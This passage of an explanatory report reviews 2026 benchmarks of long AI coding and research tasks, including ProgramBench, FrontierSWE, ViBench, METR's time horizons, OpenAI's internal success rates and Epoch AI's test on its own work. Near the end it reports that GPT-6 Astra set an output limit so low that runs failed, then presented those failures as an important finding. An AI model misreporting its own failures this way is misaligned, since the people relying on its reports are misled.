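Some tasks may also have been unfair. The researchers checked all 200 and reported that no test used a command missing from the program's documentation. An outside critic then found that the tests for seqtk, a tool for handling genetic sequences, covered two commands missing from the documentation given to the agents. Another critic found that the materials for FFmpeg contained little more than a short introduction that referred readers to the full documentation online, which the agents couldn't reach. One of MirrorCode's developers suspected that ProgramBench had either failed to get the best performance out of the models or included impossible tasks.

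The scores were all zero at first, but Snorkel AI, a data company that interviewed Yang, reports that GPT-5.5 solved the first task a week after the launch. Yang said he couldn't write FFmpeg from scratch in a month, so failing that task doesn't place a model below a human programmer.

### Tests without a program to copy

Other benchmarks give agents a goal instead of a program to reproduce. FrontierSWE, from the company Proximal, began with open-ended tasks such as optimising compilers and training models to make predictions about proteins. Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* reported that agents spent an average of 11 hours on each task and failed almost all of the tasks. Proximal later found that Claude Fable 5 had made the biggest advance since the launch, working productively for close to 20 hours on many tasks.

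The second version came out in September 2026 and has 34 tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes tasks that include rewriting git in the language Zig, decoding speech from recordings of brain activity, and training a model to forecast the weather. Each model gets five attempts at each task, with up to 20 hours per attempt, and each attempt gets a score from 0 to 100%.

The headline figure is the average of those scores, not a success rate. An agent that scores 60% on all five attempts has the same average as one that scores 100% on three and 0% on two, but only the second ever completes the task. FrontierSWE therefore also publishes the best and worst attempts. The 20 hours refer to run time, not task length.

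SWE-Marathon, the benchmark that includes a C compiler task, counts complete solutions. According to ZenML, its best setup, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, solved 26% of tasks. Unlike in ProgramBench, the agents didn't give up early. The average attempt used 31 million tokens, and the longest used 877 million. That is more than six times the output of Carlini's whole project, although the SWE-Marathon figure may also include text that the agent read.

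*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), published in November, is the newest of these benchmarks and the closest to ordinary product development. It had nine models build 17 web products modelled on widely used software. The agents received a series of feature requests, 241 in all or about 14 per product, rather than a complete specification at the start, and had to keep extending what they had already built. An AI agent then tested each finished product in a browser against a set of test plans, 544 in total, and a product passed only if it passed every plan in its set.

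The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the test plans, but at most 65% of their products worked completely. A product has 32 test plans on average, so if each had an independent 98% chance of passing, about 52% of products would pass them all. The best observed rate is somewhat higher, which suggests that faults cluster in certain products. At least 35% of the products had a fault that the tests could find, and a customer who saw only a demonstration of the working parts might easily miss it.

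Replit, which created ViBench, sells a coding agent and uses the benchmark to choose its models. It therefore has good reason to want accurate rankings, but it also benefits when building software with agents looks practical. ViBench has no measured human times either, but most of these products would probably take one programmer weeks to build.

The trend in ViBench scores is better evidence in the dispute over a ceiling than any single score. Over three releases of one model family, the share of ViBench's eight public products that worked completely on a single attempt rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost of each build fell by more than half. If agents faced a fixed limit at about a day of human work, progress should have stalled on strict tests of whole products such as ViBench.

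## Measured task length in late 2026 and the dispute over real work

The outside tests include agents rebuilding programs that would take a person weeks, but they don't give a general measure of the task length agents can handle. METR's time horizon does, and in 2026 it passed one working day at a 50% success rate on tasks with checkable answers. It is unclear whether it has passed a day at 80%, and data from inside OpenAI and Google put the figure for everyday work far below a day.

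### Claude Opus 4.6 passes a working day

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026, with a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a part of the curve fitting that discourages extreme values. The correction probably explains why the estimate fell to about 12 hours. The 95% interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The interval was so wide because METR had few long tasks. METR (2026) explained in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original chart took people eight hours or less. Cotra counted 19 tasks of more than eight hours in the data for Opus 4.6. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. METR normally makes six attempts at each task, so "some of the time" could mean one success in six. When a model solves most of the longest tasks at least occasionally, there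 are too few clear failures to show where its success rate drops below half.

The human times are also uncertain. If METR overestimates some task lengths and underestimates others, success appears to fall more gradually with length than it really does. For the strongest models, this makes the 50% horizon too long and the 80% horizon too short. In a March note on its assumptions, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for this might shorten the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. A 30% cut would reduce Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 8.4 hours, and a 60% cut would reduce it to 4.8.

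However, METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts, and the people who failed would presumably have needed longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon on checkable benchmark tasks therefore probably exceeded one day, but the margin was too small to convince a sceptic. Its four reliable successes out of 19 suggest that its 80% time horizon was still well short of a day.

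### METR's November update

On 20 November, METR published a new version of the chart in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new test suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite. According to Faisal, who cites The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

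At that rate, a horizon grows from 12 hours to 40 in a little over six months. According to Cotra, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, though it was unclear whether growth had recently sped up. Growth seems not to have slowed as models approached one day, as it should have if there were a ceiling there.

The result was also near the top of what Cotra, a well-informed forecaster, had expected in January. Her median forecast for the end of 2026 was a 24-hour horizon, and she gave about a one-in-five chance to anything above 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours, which now looks a little high.

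The new horizon is less precise than "a working week" suggests. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, because timing three people on each of thirty 40-hour tasks would take 3,600 hours, or nearly two years of one person's work, and some of those people would fail. ErnestScribbler calculated that horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another. A 40-hour horizon could then really be 17 hours, which is still about two working days, or 92 hours.

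The growth rate is more secure. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, since an error that affects all the models equally doesn't change the trend. METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible exception that ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones, but these tasks are far shorter than a day, so this flat stretch can't explain the recent growth.

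The press accounts of the update give neither a confidence interval nor an 80% horizon. If the early 2025 ratio between 50% and 80% horizons still holds, a 40-hour horizon at 50% implies seven to ten hours at 80%. METR's March note suggested that noise in human completion times makes 80% horizons look perhaps 20% too short, and correcting for this would raise the range slightly. On checkable tasks, the best models seem to be around one working day at 80% success, so the evidence doesn't yet settle the stricter, 80% version of the ceiling.

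### Tasks that need judgment

METR also tested models on tasks where no program can check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

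The likely explanation is how companies train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. That works well when a test suite or proof checker can grade thousands of attempts quickly, but is much harder when nobody can define success or when success takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a research direction.

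The models are improving at judgment too. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Apparently, a design can pass the bar and still not be good enough to use. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, partly because few such tasks exist.

These results show a weakness in judgment-heavy work, but they don't show that models are limited to tasks shorter than a day. A person can score a philosophical argument in much less than a day, so length can't be why models struggle with that task. An agent may still fail a long project because it gets one decision wrong that would take a person ten minutes to make, and longer projects contain more of these decisions.

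### How OpenAI's agents did on employees' work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike much of what people do at work. Two days before METR's update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often coding agents had completed OpenAI researchers' work tasks without human intervention. It grouped the tasks by how long the company thought a person would need.

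The first two rows of the table give OpenAI's results, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported them. The other two are rough calculations from a logistic curve through those results, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each group.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
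| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

OpenAI's agents had not reached a day of everyday work at either level of success. But the implied 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than the 3.6-month doubling time on METR's updated chart, but it doesn't suggest that growth was leveling off.

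The 80% horizon hardly moved, mainly because the agents improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, which made the curve flatter. This figure is fragile because it comes from extending the curve far below the shortest tasks in the table. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would have changed by only about five minutes.

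OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. The figures understate the improvement if researchers assigned harder work as they came to trust the agents, and overstate it if they learned which jobs agents do well and assigned more of those. The success rates also cover only work given to agents, and researchers presumably kept some of the least suitable tasks for themselves.

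The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded an estimated 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving, which runs finished models for users. That 54-point gap is much larger than the 11-point gap between the two task-length groups in October. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, described the weaker result as stumbling on "core software engineering", which is too broad a term for one specialised type of code.

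Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title, announced that the company had an automated "research intern". OpenAI meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim and the rates above can both be right, because agents may complete some clearly described tasks of several days while failing most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that researchers actually give them.

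An agent that usually needs help can still be valuable. Answering a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents.

### Naam's ratios of 33 and 41

The day after METR's update, Naam calculated that 80% horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times longer than the 80% horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one inside Google. Google's data come from the Gemini 4 Argon model card.

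Naam puts Google's 80% horizon at about nine minutes. His central estimate for OpenAI works out to about 12 minutes, and Faisal quotes an adjusted figure of 16 minutes. These figures are close to the rough calculation in the table.

Naam calculated each ratio from a company's data and an estimated horizon for the corresponding model. The estimates are based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rather than METR's own measurements of those models. The ECI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, and people have used the relation between ECI scores and METR's horizons to estimate horizons for models METR hasn't measured.

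Multiplying Naam's ratios by the internal horizons gives benchmark horizons of about six to nine hours at 80% success. That is similar to the seven to ten hours that METR's November result implies, so this part of the calculation looks reasonable. Naam also gives much larger ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. These use an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September, so part of the difference seems to come from comparing different models.

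The two sides of the ratio measure different things, starting with what counts as a success. METR counts a task as a success if the agent's work passes a check, while OpenAI counts one if the agent finishes without human intervention. Under OpenAI's definition, a task that was going well could count as a failure because a researcher changed her mind and stepped in.

METR also times newcomers to a project, whereas OpenAI's estimates may be for an employee who already knows the code. If a newcomer would take three times as long, the 2 hours 13 minutes in the table would be nearly seven hours on METR's scale.

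Using 80% as the standard also makes the comparison very sensitive to impossible tasks, which Naam lists among the objections he answers. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and its success rate follows a logistic curve with a slope of 1, which gives it an 80% horizon of 10 hours. Now suppose 15% of its assignments fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as a missing permission or a research idea that can't work. The 80% horizon falls to 2.5 hours, while the 50% horizon falls only to 28. If 20% of assignments fail this way, no task is short enough for the agent to succeed 80% of the time.

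A ratio of 33 or 41 at 80% could therefore come largely from a minority of impossible tasks. This explanation is much weaker at 50%, where METR's 40 hours is about 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's data. Nearly half of OpenAI's tasks would have to be impossible to account for that. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from unclear goals, differences in how well the human workers know the project, and work that is hard to check.

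METR had warned about such a gap on its website, where it says that it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to "range over several orders of magnitude" and that its own tasks are much cleaner than real jobs. Naam's main complaint about AI forecasts is that they treat the METR chart as a prediction of what agents will do in an ordinary job. His comparison is therefore a good reason not to read the chart that way, but it isn't evidence that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

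Naam also argues that the gap is growing, and Faisal reports that it has roughly tripled since June. But that comparison again uses 80% horizons, where progress inside OpenAI looks slowest. The company's success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled between March and October, so the same data are weak evidence that agents are stuck below one day.

Anthropic is missing from the comparison because it hasn't published similar data. Naam discusses the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, which outsiders can't check. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in November, but Naam complains that the company made METR redact the most compelling evidence.

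### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch AI tested models on its staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools. Each task has a list of requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet, and a score of 100% means that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to a model.

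In October, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a person had submitted it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. Those two had the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, but none of the six met the employee standard.

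The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. This resembles the silent failure that Gorman describes, because the experiment ran to the end and produced a report with a wrong conclusion, which would have passed an automatic check that the report existed.

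Epoch AI's test provides evidence on whether agents can work without someone correcting them on everyday tasks that require a lot of judgment. The published results don't include how long the tasks take people, so readers can't tell whether agents do worse after one day of work than after one hour. The requirements agents meet may be the easier ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that they are 65% of the way to doing the job.

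How Epoch AI maintains the test also affects the result. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models can do, models will keep falling short on the rest even as they take over more of the work.
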